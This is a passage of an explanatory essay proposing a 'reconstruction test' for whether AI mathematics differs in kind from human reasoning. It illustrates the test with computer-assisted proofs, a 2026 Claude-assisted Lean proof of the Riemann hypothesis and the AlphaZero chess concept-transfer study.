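If an AI thinks differently in kind, experts should keep failing to reconstruct its proof as they put in more effort, but should start to succeed on the controls. If the difference is only one of degree, more effort should eventually let them reconstruct the AI's proof too, though perhaps later than the controls. The table uses invented scores on the four tasks to show how the results might look in each case.

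| Proof | After 50 hours | After 200 hours | After 800 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| AI proof, difference in degree | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| AI proof, difference in kind | 10% | 10% | 10% |

After 50 hours the two possibilities are indistinguishable, although the AI's proof is already harder than the controls. Only the trend separates them.

### From failure to a difference in kind

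The argument behind the test has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI's result is correct.
2. Experts with ample time and help cannot reconstruct it.
3. If the AI had used a procedure that people could learn, these experts would have been able to reconstruct the result.
4. Therefore, the AI used a procedure that people could not learn.

A proof assistant can establish the first premise. The second always goes slightly beyond the evidence, since we can observe only that experts have not succeeded so far. The third is the weakest. The AI may have found the proof through a search that anyone could learn to carry out but that yields no general idea, the theorem may have no short proof, or the experts may have lacked time or motivation. Mathematicians and ordinary computer programs produced examples of all three before language models could prove anything difficult, so these can serve as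 controls.

A finished proof does not always show how its author found it. Mathematicians leave out their dead ends when they write up a result, and an AI may do the same. If experts fully reconstruct an AI's proof, they have shown that people can understand the result, but they may still not know how the AI found it. A successful reconstruction is therefore much weaker evidence against the procedure claim than against the claim that the result is beyond human understanding.

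### Checking and finding

P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. Many problems have solutions that anyone can check, but nobody knows a quick way to find them. A fast computer can solve some of these by trying possibilities, and the solution will give no sign of how it was found.

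The best-known example of a mathematical proof by such a search concerns Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers such as 6, 8 and 10, where 6² + 8² = 10². Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that they cannot. Such a division is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but becomes impossible when 7,825 is included.

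The researchers could not try every division, because there are 2^7825 of them. They used a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a long list of either-or conditions. In *The Science of Brute Force*, Heule and Kullmann (2017) illustrate the method with the smaller problem of colouring the numbers 1 to 9 red or blue so that no two different numbers are both the same colour as their sum. If 1 and 3 are blue, then 2 and 4 must be red, because 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. So 6 must be blue, because 2 + 4 = 6. That forces 7 and 9 to be red, because 1 + 6 = 7 and 3 + 6 = 9. But then 2, 7 and 9 are all red, which breaks the rule because 2 + 7 = 9. This chain of reasoning eliminates 128 of the 512 possible colourings, and six chains eliminate them all.

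Heule and colleagues divided the Pythagorean triples problem into a million parts, which 800 processor cores worked on for about two days. The resulting proof filled almost 200 terabytes. The researchers described such proofs as, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information". According to Quanta Magazine's *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle* (2025), the mathematician Timothy Gowers called this one "the most disgusting proof ever".

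People can explain a little of the result. In every successful division of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Both pairs form a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 cannot join either group. This explains why no successful division can include 7,825, but not why those four numbers are always grouped this way. Experts who tried the reconstruction test would therefore probably get stuck on this proof, although people wrote every rule the solver followed. Heule also adjusted the program's settings by hand, which cut the estimated computing time from 300,000 hours to 35,000.

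Heule told Quanta Magazine that automated reasoning has to be "something completely different" from human reasoning, and that all his successes depend on this insight. He is right that no mathematician would choose to work this way, but a person with enough time and paper could do it after a short lesson, so the difference is one of degree.

Checking can also be hard. Anyone with a computer can check a successful division of the numbers up to 7,824 in a second, but Heule and colleagues needed about 16,000 processor hours to check that no division exists for 7,825, nearly half the time it took to find the proof. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016), in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, repeated the check with a program they had proved correct. This check took 2,608 processor days, or more than 62,000 hours. A large gap in difficulty between finding and checking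 therefore explains some puzzling results but not all.

A mathematician later found a readable proof of part of a related computer result. Paul Erdős conjectured that in any endless list of +1s and −1s, you can exceed any limit by choosing a step size and adding up entries at that spacing. In 2014 a SAT solver proved the conjecture for a limit of 2 by showing that every list of 1,161 entries has such a sum that exceeds it. The proof took up about a gigabyte. Terence Tao then published a proof for every limit that people can read, but it uses a different argument from the computer's. As Heule and Kullmann point out, the exact figure of 1,161 still depends on the computer proof. Before a reconstruction test starts, the researcher should therefore decide whether a new proof of the same theorem counts as success. It would show that people can explain why the theorem is true, but not that they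 can follow the machine's reasoning.

### Theorems with only long proofs

A proof may be long because the theorem has no shorter one. Suppose a formula could use the length of any theorem to set an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. A computer could then decide whether any statement was a theorem by checking every possible proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can decide this for the usual systems of mathematics. No such formula exists, therefore, and even the shortest proofs of some short theorems are extremely long.

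Kurt Gödel added in the same year that a proof's length depends on the system it is written in. His speed-up theorem states that moving to a stronger system can shorten some proofs enormously. An example is the sentence "This sentence has no proof in system S of fewer than a billion symbols." If it had such a proof, S could also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that the sentence is false, so S would contradict itself. The sentence is therefore true if S is consistent. S can also prove it, for example by checking every shorter candidate, but any proof in S needs at least a billion symbols. The argument above takes only a few lines because it adds the assumption that S is consistent. Any solver confined to S, human or machine, would need at least a billion symbols.

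Heule and Kullmann define "alien" truths as short statements that have only very long proofs, regardless of who found the proof. They place theorems on a scale from human to alien. The result that a Sudoku puzzle with a unique solution needs at least 17 starting numbers is near the alien end. A computer established it by ruling out about 5.5 billion cases. The four-colour theorem is nearer the human end, because people designed the division into cases and the computer only checked them.

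Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976 using Kempe's strategy. Kempe had tried to show that every map contains one of six simple arrangements of countries, and that one can always remove the arrangement, colour the rest and put it back. Appel and Haken needed 1,482 arrangements. They later wrote that the proof's length and unprecedented use of computers had dismayed mathematicians who had not followed the work.

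*The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), by the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko, is the best-known statement of this discomfort. He held that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning a mathematician can go through all of it and see that the conclusion follows. Nobody could do this with the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof. In Tymoczko's view, they had filled a gap in the proof with the result of a well-designed experiment, so anyone who accepted the theorem was accepting a new idea of what a proof is. Secco and Pereira (2017) trace how the dispute that followed drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments.

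Mathematicians can understand a proof they cannot survey, and they understand this one fairly well. They can explain its strategy and have adapted it several times. In 1997 a team reduced the number of arrangements to 633. In March 2026 another team published a proof with 8,202, chosen so that a computer can process many of them at once. This makes colouring a map much faster. Quanta Magazine reports that the number of steps for a map with n countries fell from about n² to about n log n. For a million countries, that is a drop from a trillion steps to roughly 20 million, ignoring constant factors. Adapting an argument to a new purpose is one of the tasks in the reconstruction test, and the 2026 team passed it.

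Mathematicians still lack a simple reason why four colours are enough. Robin Thomas, who worked on the 1997 proof, wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the theorem was "not yet fully understood". Carsten Thomassen, a member of the 2026 team, still wants a proof without a computer. Although people designed the proof, leading specialists have found only part of an explanation in fifty years.

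### Short proofs that resist explanation

Length cannot be the whole story, because some short machine proofs have also been hard to understand. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations were enough to generate all of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them state that order and grouping do not matter in addition. The third, with n(x) for "not x", is:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

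Robbins, the logician Alfred Tarski and many of Tarski's students failed to solve the problem. The web page *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) reports that McCune's program EQP solved it in October 1996. EQP combines equations to derive new ones until it reaches its goal. Steve Winker had already proved by hand that it was enough to find two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*, McCune's 14 searches took about five weeks of computer time, and the successful one took about eight days.

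EQP's proof had only about 15 steps, and mathematicians checked it by hand, so it was surveyable in Tymoczko's sense. Yet the Encyclopedia of Mathematics reports that careful study of the proof had yielded little insight into the problem, and that every other proof known by 2000 was based on it. In *The Robbins problem*, Kauffman (2001) rewrote the problem in a different notation and argued that this made the proof accessible to people. This is one mathematician's account, not a controlled test, but it suggests that a proof can look inhuman for five years because of how a program wrote it down. Experts in a reconstruction test should therefore be free to rewrite the proof.

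Another machine proof about Boolean algebra has held out for much longer. In 2000 Stephen Wolfram discovered that a single equation is enough to generate the whole subject:

((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c

Wolfram (2025), in *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, describes a computer proof that all of Boolean algebra follows from the single equation ((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c. The dot can stand for "not both", so that a·b is false only when a and b are both true. Confirming that the equation holds is easy, by trying every combination of true and false, but proving that the rest of Boolean algebra follows from it is hard. The proof has 307 steps, and the first 104 steps of a similar proof establish only that a·b = b·a. Wolfram writes that in 25 years nobody had made much headway in understanding why the proof works.

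Wolfram tried several ways to make the proof understandable. He looked for common combinations of symbols worth naming, but naming them would not have shortened the proof much. Adding useful facts as extra starting points cut the proof of another theorem from 56 steps to 9, but those steps were still remarkably hard to follow. He also asked language models, which either wrongly assumed that grouping does not matter for this operation or wrote general essays about the proof. Those models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their failure is weak evidence of what current ones could do.

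The proof's length also depends heavily on the use of intermediate results. Most steps in the 104-step version combine two earlier results into a new one. When Wolfram replaced each of these results with its own derivation, so that every step used only the original equation, the proof grew to 83,314 steps. Someone who saw only the longer version might think an incomprehensible mind had produced it, even though it is the same proof.

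Wolfram doubts that anyone will ever find an explanation. He thinks the theorem may be an example of what he calls computational irreducibility, where the only way to learn the outcome of a process is to go through its steps. If he is right, experts may never be able to explain some control cases, even though conventional programs produced them. This is a serious problem for the test, whose prediction assumes that experts will eventually explain the controls. Compared with a human proof of similar length, Wolfram's would look like the work of a different kind of mind. However, he does not say how many other people tried to understand it or how long they spent. If few specialists worked on it, the twenty-five years without an explanation may have involved less effort than one well-funded year.

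### Time and motivation

The largest human-made control is the classification of the finite simple groups. A group is a system of operations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of three infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. According to *Big mathematics* (Remmert and Waldecker, 2026), the proof runs to between 10,000 and 15,000 pages in about 500 articles by more than 100 mathematicians. Reading it at ten pages per working day would take at least four years.

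The mathematicians classifying the finite simple groups agreed around 1980 that they had finished, but had left a known gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004. Scientific American (2015) reported that Aschbacher, Smith and two colleagues might be the only living people who understood the proof. The youngest of the four was 66. One of them, Ronald Solomon, said he did not know that anyone had read everything. In a passage reproduced in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher wrote that the classification was "not an ordinary proof because of its length and complexity".

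The result of a reconstruction test of this proof would depend almost entirely on who took part. Those four might have passed, but for years most other specialists in group theory would have failed. A different way of thinking could not explain their failure, since people had devised every step. Solomon and others have been writing a shorter, more orderly version, which they expected to take 3,000 to 4,000 pages. But they have found it hard to recruit younger mathematicians, many of whom consider the theorem finished and want to work on something new.

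Such division of labour is also ordinary on a smaller scale. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Live Science that some papers have 20 authors, each of whom understands only their own part. Heule thinks mathematicians overvalue understanding and should care more about whether they can trust a result. If more of them come to agree, they will leave more correct proofs unexplained simply because nobody has tried to explain them. It is also too early to conclude much from experts' difficulties with a proof that is only a few weeks old.

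### Ruelle's prediction

Well before language models could do mathematics, the mathematical physicist David Ruelle predicted in *Post-human mathematics* (Ruelle, 2013) that a creative computer would probably do it quite differently from people. The computer might prove an interesting theorem with a proof that people could not understand. Or it might prove a theorem that people could not understand even when it was stated, though they would see that it was important because it settled questions they did understand. People might then watch a computer do mathematics much as a chimpanzee might watch a scientist read a book on advanced algebra.

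Ruelle's reasons mostly concern speed and memory. The brain is slow, makes mistakes and can hold only about seven items in mind at once, so people write mathematics in small pieces and invent definitions to keep the pieces short. *The nature of properly human mathematics* (Ruelle, 2022) argues that limited working memory partly explains why human mathematics is organised around concepts. A computer that can hold thousands of pages in memory has less need for concepts. This plausibly explains how a difference in degree could lead to a very different style of mathematics. It does not yet establish a difference in kind, because a person with a vastly larger working memory might write mathematics as the computer does.

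An impenetrable proof would not be distinctive evidence, and Ruelle gives the four-colour proof as an example of one. An impenetrable statement would be more unusual. The statements of all the control theorems here fit in a few lines, and a patient beginner could learn what they mean. But if a statement were impenetrable only because of its length, the obstacle would again be memory.

Ruelle also raises the possibility that computers might differ from people in more than speed and memory, by developing their own background of theoretical ideas with no structure that people could recognise. One sign of this might be a set of intermediate results that recur in a computer's proofs and that no expert can interpret. Testing for this sign requires a control, because Wolfram found something similar in the output of an ordinary search program. He had it prove 1,341 facts about Boolean algebra from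 his equation, and the same 49 intermediate results appeared in every proof. Many were long, and he could find no small set of familiar landmarks among them. They recurred because the program began by combining the equation with itself, which produced these results.

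## The reconstruction test applied to the AI proofs of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no written version that a person could follow. It is well suited to the reconstruction test because it correctly solves a famous problem, an AI largely produced it, and nobody understood it on the day it came out. Nobody has run the test on it with named experts, fixed hours and control cases. But mathematicians immediately began trying to understand the proof in public, and their efforts provide some of the evidence the test is meant to collect.

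### The theorem and the timeline

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers, an error of only 38,262 according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026). If the hypothesis is true, the error stays small however far one counts. Up to a number x, it is at most √x × ln x ÷ (8π), which is about 1.1 million when x is a trillion.

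Riemann had found that the error depends on where the zeta function equals zero. His hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on one line in the plane of complex numbers. The generalised Riemann hypothesis is the same claim about a family of related functions, which are used to answer questions such as how many primes end in 3 rather than 7. Alpöge's files contain proofs of both hypotheses.

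| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | First entry in Alpöge's timeline of the work, "Stepanov determinant" |
| 16 November | Last entry, "GRH", for the generalised Riemann hypothesis |
| 20 November | Alpöge releases the Lean proof; a rival draft written without AI becomes public |
| 21 November | Two Lean organisations certify the proof |
| 22 November | Michael Rubinstein's explanatory draft reaches 265 pages |
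| 23 November | Alpöge says that his figure of 250,000 pages was a joke |
| 25 November | Anthropic researchers release versions of about 76,000 and 300,000 lines |
| 29 November | Axiom Math announces an extension to more functions |
| By 1 December | Two written versions of more than 1,000 pages are available |
| Early December | A group in Zagreb reports that mathematicians understand the key elements well |

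### Who contributed what

Alpöge described the work in a four-page note, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. According to the note, Alpöge chose the direction. He wanted to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler "toy" problem, and he found the situation involving primes that most resembled it. Claude then produced dozens of steps that astonished him, and he wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line".

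He also admits in his note that he had mastered little of the result. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) mentions his limited command of higher-rank automorphic forms, a kind of highly symmetric function that the proof depends on. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported that he took his description of Claude's contributions from a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". So the main evidence about who did what is the recollection of one participant, who works for the company that sells Claude and did not follow all of Claude's part. A complete record of the sessions would be much better evidence.

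The origin of the first idea is also unclear. thezvi attributes the "Stepanov determinant" of 6 October to OpenAI, which had just proved a weaker version of the hypothesis. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) instead treats that date as the start of Alpöge's own work. Anyone crediting Claude with an idea that people were unlikely to have would first need to settle such questions.

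### Verification

The proof is correct. Lean FRO, a non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematics library, announced their "full confidence" in it within a day. A file that Lean accepts could still fail to prove the Riemann hypothesis if its author had stated a different theorem or assumed something unproved. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched the theorem in the files to the library's statement of the hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files and found that they rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

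Lean itself might have a bug. A small program called the kernel does its checking, and other people have written their own kernels in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Several of these kernels accepted the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. The checkers also worked from an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

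In Sutherland's run, con-leche finished the verification in about three and a quarter minutes. A person looking at one line a second, without sleeping, would take 201 days to see all 17,374,215 lines. Earlier computer proofs had already separated verification from understanding, but the gap has rarely been so large.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The length of the original turned out to be a poor measure of how difficult the mathematics was. Alpöge's note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure as the reason no human could check the proof. Three days later he said that he had been joking and apologised. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported that he also acknowledged that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material.

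Volunteers had meanwhile started a project called rh-trim to map and shrink the code. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports their main finding that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, including many established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. A human author would have cited textbooks and papers for most of this.

The final theorems never used about 8% of the code, but the volunteers could not get the files to compile without it. Nearly all the code served some purpose, though often in a very roundabout way. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two complete rewrites made with Claude, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. An ordinary computer can build the compact version in an hour or two, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful server.

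Sernau partly described his method. He replaced definitions with their full contents until he had one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications that the divisions between files had hidden, and then reorganized the result. Some parts needed new arguments. For example, the rewrite avoids a section of the original related to Vandiver's conjecture, an old problem about prime numbers.

Anyone who ran the reconstruction test on 20 November would have given experts a text more than 200 times longer than necessary. If they had failed, we would have learned about Claude's first draft. The rewrite removes much of this problem, but a mathematician who masters it has understood an argument that differs in places from the one Claude first found. Claude wrote all the code and documentation of the rewrite, with direction and advice from people. No mathematician had read the rewrite in full when it came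 out.

Haste and carelessness can also make a proof hard to follow. Quanta Magazine described an earlier proof by Alpöge that confused other specialists until Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago wrote a clearer version. Alpöge blamed his write-up, because he had been too excited to take the time to explain the result properly.

### The argument in known concepts

Mathematicians can already describe the central idea in familiar terms. It derives from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument about a simpler analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. To show that a set of points is small, we construct a polynomial that is zero many times over at every point in the set, as (x − 2)³ is zero three times at x = 2. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it is zero 20 times at each point, the set has at most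 50 points.

Stepanov used calculus to show that his zeros were repeated, but there is no calculus of whole numbers. The natural substitute for a repeated zero is divisibility by a high power of a prime. The nineteenth-century mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev had already used divisibility to limit the number of primes. For example, the number of ways to choose 10 things from 20 is 184,756. This number must be divisible by every prime between 10 and 20 (11, 13, 17 and 19) and less than 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576. The product of those primes therefore cannot exceed about a million. The same reasoning with larger numbers shows that primes cannot be too common.

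Chebyshev's method gives only a rough limit. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, explains the new proof in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises its main idea as a conflict between divisibility and size. The proof constructs objects that are divisible by very high powers of primes, so they must be large, and then shows that they cannot be that large unless the primes are spread as evenly as Riemann supposed. It builds these objects with a chain of theta lifts, each of which adds more divisibility. A theta lift is a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries.

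Alpöge singled out one of Claude's suggestions as likely to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Claude proposed that the chain should have about √X lifts when the proof counts primes up to X. A simplified calculation shows why this length works. Suppose that a chain of m lifts multiplies the error in the count of primes by m, and that the proof can limit the multiplied error to X + m². The original error is then at most X/m + m. For X = 1,000,000, chains of 100 and 10,000 lifts both give a limit of 10,100, while a chain of 1,000 gives 2,000. The best length is √X, which limits the error to 2√X. Apart from smaller factors, this is the limit the Riemann hypothesis requires.

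Someone who has followed this can also say what would go wrong if the assumptions changed. If the second term grew as m³ instead of m², the error would be at most X/m + m². The best chain would have about 79 lifts, and the limit would be about 18,900, too weak to prove the hypothesis. This covers only a small, simplified piece of the proof, but it is the kind of understanding the reconstruction test is meant to check. An idea can surprise specialists and still look natural once they see the reason for it. Alpöge himself wrote of the choice of √X, "what else could it be?"

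### How much people have reconstructed

Siniša Slijepčević, who leads a group at the University of Zagreb, told srednja.hr (*Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*) that at least ten descriptions of the proof's basic ideas appeared within 24 hours. He estimates that they covered only the top 15 to 20 percent of the proof. The hardest part was the exact construction of the chain of lifts, which he calls the theta tower. He compares it to a very deep hole that his group had to dig out layer by layer.

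Several dozen AI agents did most of the reconstruction over four days, while mathematicians sent them hundreds of prompts to keep them from getting lost in the original's messy structure. Slijepčević calls this more an engineering feat than a mathematical one. His group also recognised results by the Croatian mathematicians Marko Tadić and Goran Muić in some of the key steps, although the code mentioned neither.

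Other written versions also depended heavily on AI. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini for his 265-page draft, which left several intermediate results unproved. He also wrote a 45-page guide. Bartosz Naskręcki prepared a version of 1,155 pages, and a project called rh-lean-roadmap published one of 1,687. Nobody had independently reviewed either of these two versions in full by 1 December. Each is roughly a tenth as long as the human proof that classifies the finite simple groups. At ten pages per working day, Naskręcki's version would take nearly six months to read.

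The table compares what had happened by early December with what the test asks.

| Question | Answer by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Is the proof correct, and does it prove the right theorem? | Yes |
| Can experts outline it in known concepts? | Yes, within days |
| Has anyone read all of it? | Not when the rewrite appeared; Slijepčević expects a full human check to take several years |
| Can people adapt it to a variant? | Partly; AI may have done much of the work |
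| Can experts say which step fails without a given assumption, or find a planted error? | Untested for the whole proof |
| Do they do better on control cases? | Untested |

The fourth answer refers mainly to Axiom Math, a company that develops AI for mathematics. The company extended the method to the zeta functions of certain larger number systems, including the numbers of the form a + b√2 with a and b rational. An independent check confirmed that the new Lean files compile, but the files assume three outside theorems, and somebody still has to confirm that the files state them correctly. The extension shows that the method is adaptable, but it would be evidence of human understanding only if people had worked out what to change.

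This is a respectable result for two weeks' work. Specialists took eleven years to notice the mistake in Kempe's short proof of the four-colour theorem. At the start of December, James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, correctly said that no human yet fully understood the Riemann proof. But the test is for failure that persists as experts put in more time, and so far their understanding has grown every week.

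### What the proof counts against

The evidence counts most clearly against the claim that Claude solved the problem with concepts that people cannot have. Terence Tao of UCLA wrote on the day of the release that the argument appeared to draw on the full strength of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a large body of theory that connects prime numbers with symmetric functions. Two number theorists made similar points. Filippo Nuccio thought the argument contained almost all the number theory of the last 50 years, and Ana Caraiani stressed the human-made structures it rests on. If Claude had relied on concepts beyond human reach, experts should have got stuck on objects they could not interpret. The theta tower was the most likely candidate for such an object, and people can now describe how to build it.

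The use of Lean makes this evidence somewhat weaker than it looks. Alpöge's files depend directly only on Mathlib, a library written for human mathematicians, so Claude had to construct every new object from Mathlib's definitions. If Claude used unfamiliar concepts while searching for the proof, it would have had to translate them before Lean could accept it. Even so, a translated concept could have appeared as a long definition with no purpose any expert could see, whereas rh-trim mostly found established theory.

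The test allows experts to question an AI, so the AI help they had does not invalidate the result, but it does change what counts as success. A 1,000-page explanation that an AI wrote and nobody has read shows that the proof can be put into ordinary mathematical language, but not that a person understands it. A fair comparison would also give experts the same AI tools for the control cases.

The test does not refute the discovery claim, which is that AI reaches ideas people can understand but were unlikely to find. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis, and Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. According to Understanding AI, he said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new link between unconnected areas. Claude and Alpöge seem to have found something closer to a new link.

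A human proof might yet weaken the discovery claim. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a proof without AI, and he showed it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Ravi Vakil of Stanford made its existence public a few hours after Alpöge's release. The draft is more than 900 pages long, and Masullo says it has problems and is far from ready. If he can repair it, he will have solved the problem without AI at about the same time, which would undermine the idea that only an AI was likely to succeed. It would not show that people would readily have found Claude's ideas, because Masullo took a different route. A finished version would also be an excellent control case, as a long human proof of the same theorem.

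The test gives almost no evidence about the procedure claim, because the Lean files reveal little about how Claude arrived at √X. It may have tried many lengths, balanced the terms as in the calculation above, or done something no mathematician would recognise. The mathematician Thomas Bloom compared the proof with OpenAI's earlier partial result and found Alpöge's more algebraic and OpenAI's more analytic. Human mathematicians differ in the same way, so the comparison doesn't support the idea that AI has a single style of its own.

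Many mathematicians care more about what they can learn from a proof than about where it came from. Tao has spoken of learning almost nothing from the Riemann proof, and Maynard called it "slightly unsatisfying" that AI had produced it. These reactions are compatible with Caraiani's point, since a proof can consist entirely of familiar parts without making clear why the theorem is true. Slijepčević says mathematicians agree that this is not the most elegant possible proof. He hopes that an idea buried in it will complete one of several shorter, unfinished arguments that people had already found.

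### The unit-distance and Hodge results

Two other results from OpenAI's systems in 2026 show how much the outcome of the test depends on the problem and on how long people have had. The first, announced in May, disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a flat surface. Seven points can have 12 such pairs if six of them form a regular hexagon around the seventh. With more points, a square grid gives many such pairs if one chooses the unit carefully. If the unit is five grid steps, each point far from the edge has 12 neighbours at that distance, four along the grid lines and eight on diagonals, because 3² + 4² = 5².

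In a larger grid, points can have more neighbours at a single distance, but the number grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and specifically that the average number of neighbours one unit away grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of the number of points. OpenAI's model used existing ideas to build arrangements that exceed this limit, and mathematicians then tidied and extended the argument.

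Humans come close to fully passing the reconstruction test here, which counts strongly against the concept claim in this case. The discovery claim fits the result well, since the ingredients were available to everyone and an AI was the first to combine them successfully. People had six months with the unit-distance disproof before the Riemann proof appeared, and a disproof of this kind is also easier to understand because one good construction is enough.

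The second is a partial result on the Hodge conjecture, another of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. Roughly, the conjecture is that certain features of a shape defined by polynomial equations, which mathematicians can detect with calculus, always come from smaller shapes inside it that are also defined by such equations. At least one specialist doubted that anyone yet understood OpenAI's argument.

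That doubt is a reason to run the test, but the test has not yet confirmed it. Few people know enough to attempt an explanation, and they have had many other things to read. In October alone, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, in what mathematicians now call "The Drop".

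## Whether experts can be taught what the machine knows

Mathematicians who want to understand an AI's proof usually have to work backwards from the finished text. With a game-playing program, researchers can instead find a pattern inside the program that helps it choose its moves, teach that pattern to expert players, and measure whether the players then solve problems they couldn't solve before. This is a better test of the concept claim, which says that AI uses concepts people cannot have, because the experts do not have to discover the concept unaided.

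If people learn the concept and apply it to new cases, the concept claim is false for that concept. But learners can get the right answers with a substitute, as Fagot's baboons apparently did by judging variety. A good final test therefore includes cases where a likely substitute would give the wrong answer.

Failure is harder to interpret than success. The researchers may have extracted a mixture of two concepts, chosen examples that share some irrelevant feature, or allowed too little time for learning. Any of these mistakes could keep experts from learning an idea that a good coach could teach them.

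### AlphaZero's chess concepts

The best-known experiment of this kind used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search that explores how the game might continue. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that the network contains many human chess concepts, although it never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players lack.

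They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker. Those differences probably involved something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

For each of these positions, the researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones it had considered. Each position produces a pattern of activity in the network, which is a list of 16,384 numbers in one of the layers they studied. They searched for a second list, called a concept vector, that gives the chosen continuation a higher score than the rejected ones at every move. To compute the score, they multiplied the two lists entry by entry and added up the results.

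Suppose a layer had only three numbers, (5, 2, 1) for the chosen continuation and (3, 2, 4) for a rejected one. The vector (1, 0, 0) gives scores of 5 and 3, so it separates them. The vector (2, 1, 0) also works, with scores of 12 and 8, but the method picks the first because its entries add up to less. Favoring smaller sums tends to leave most entries at zero, which removes irrelevant information.

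Many of the resulting vectors represented known ideas or applied to a single position, so Schut and colleagues used two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if this early version learned faster than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

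The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. In the layer with 16,384 numbers, activity varied in 8,269 independent directions during AlphaZero's games, compared with 7,857 during the human games. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its vector more accurately from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in the human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates. The filter identifies concepts that are more typical of AlphaZero's play, but it doesn't show that no human has them.

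Four grandmasters who had held world championship titles then took the test. Each tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lessons | Solved after the lessons |
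|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

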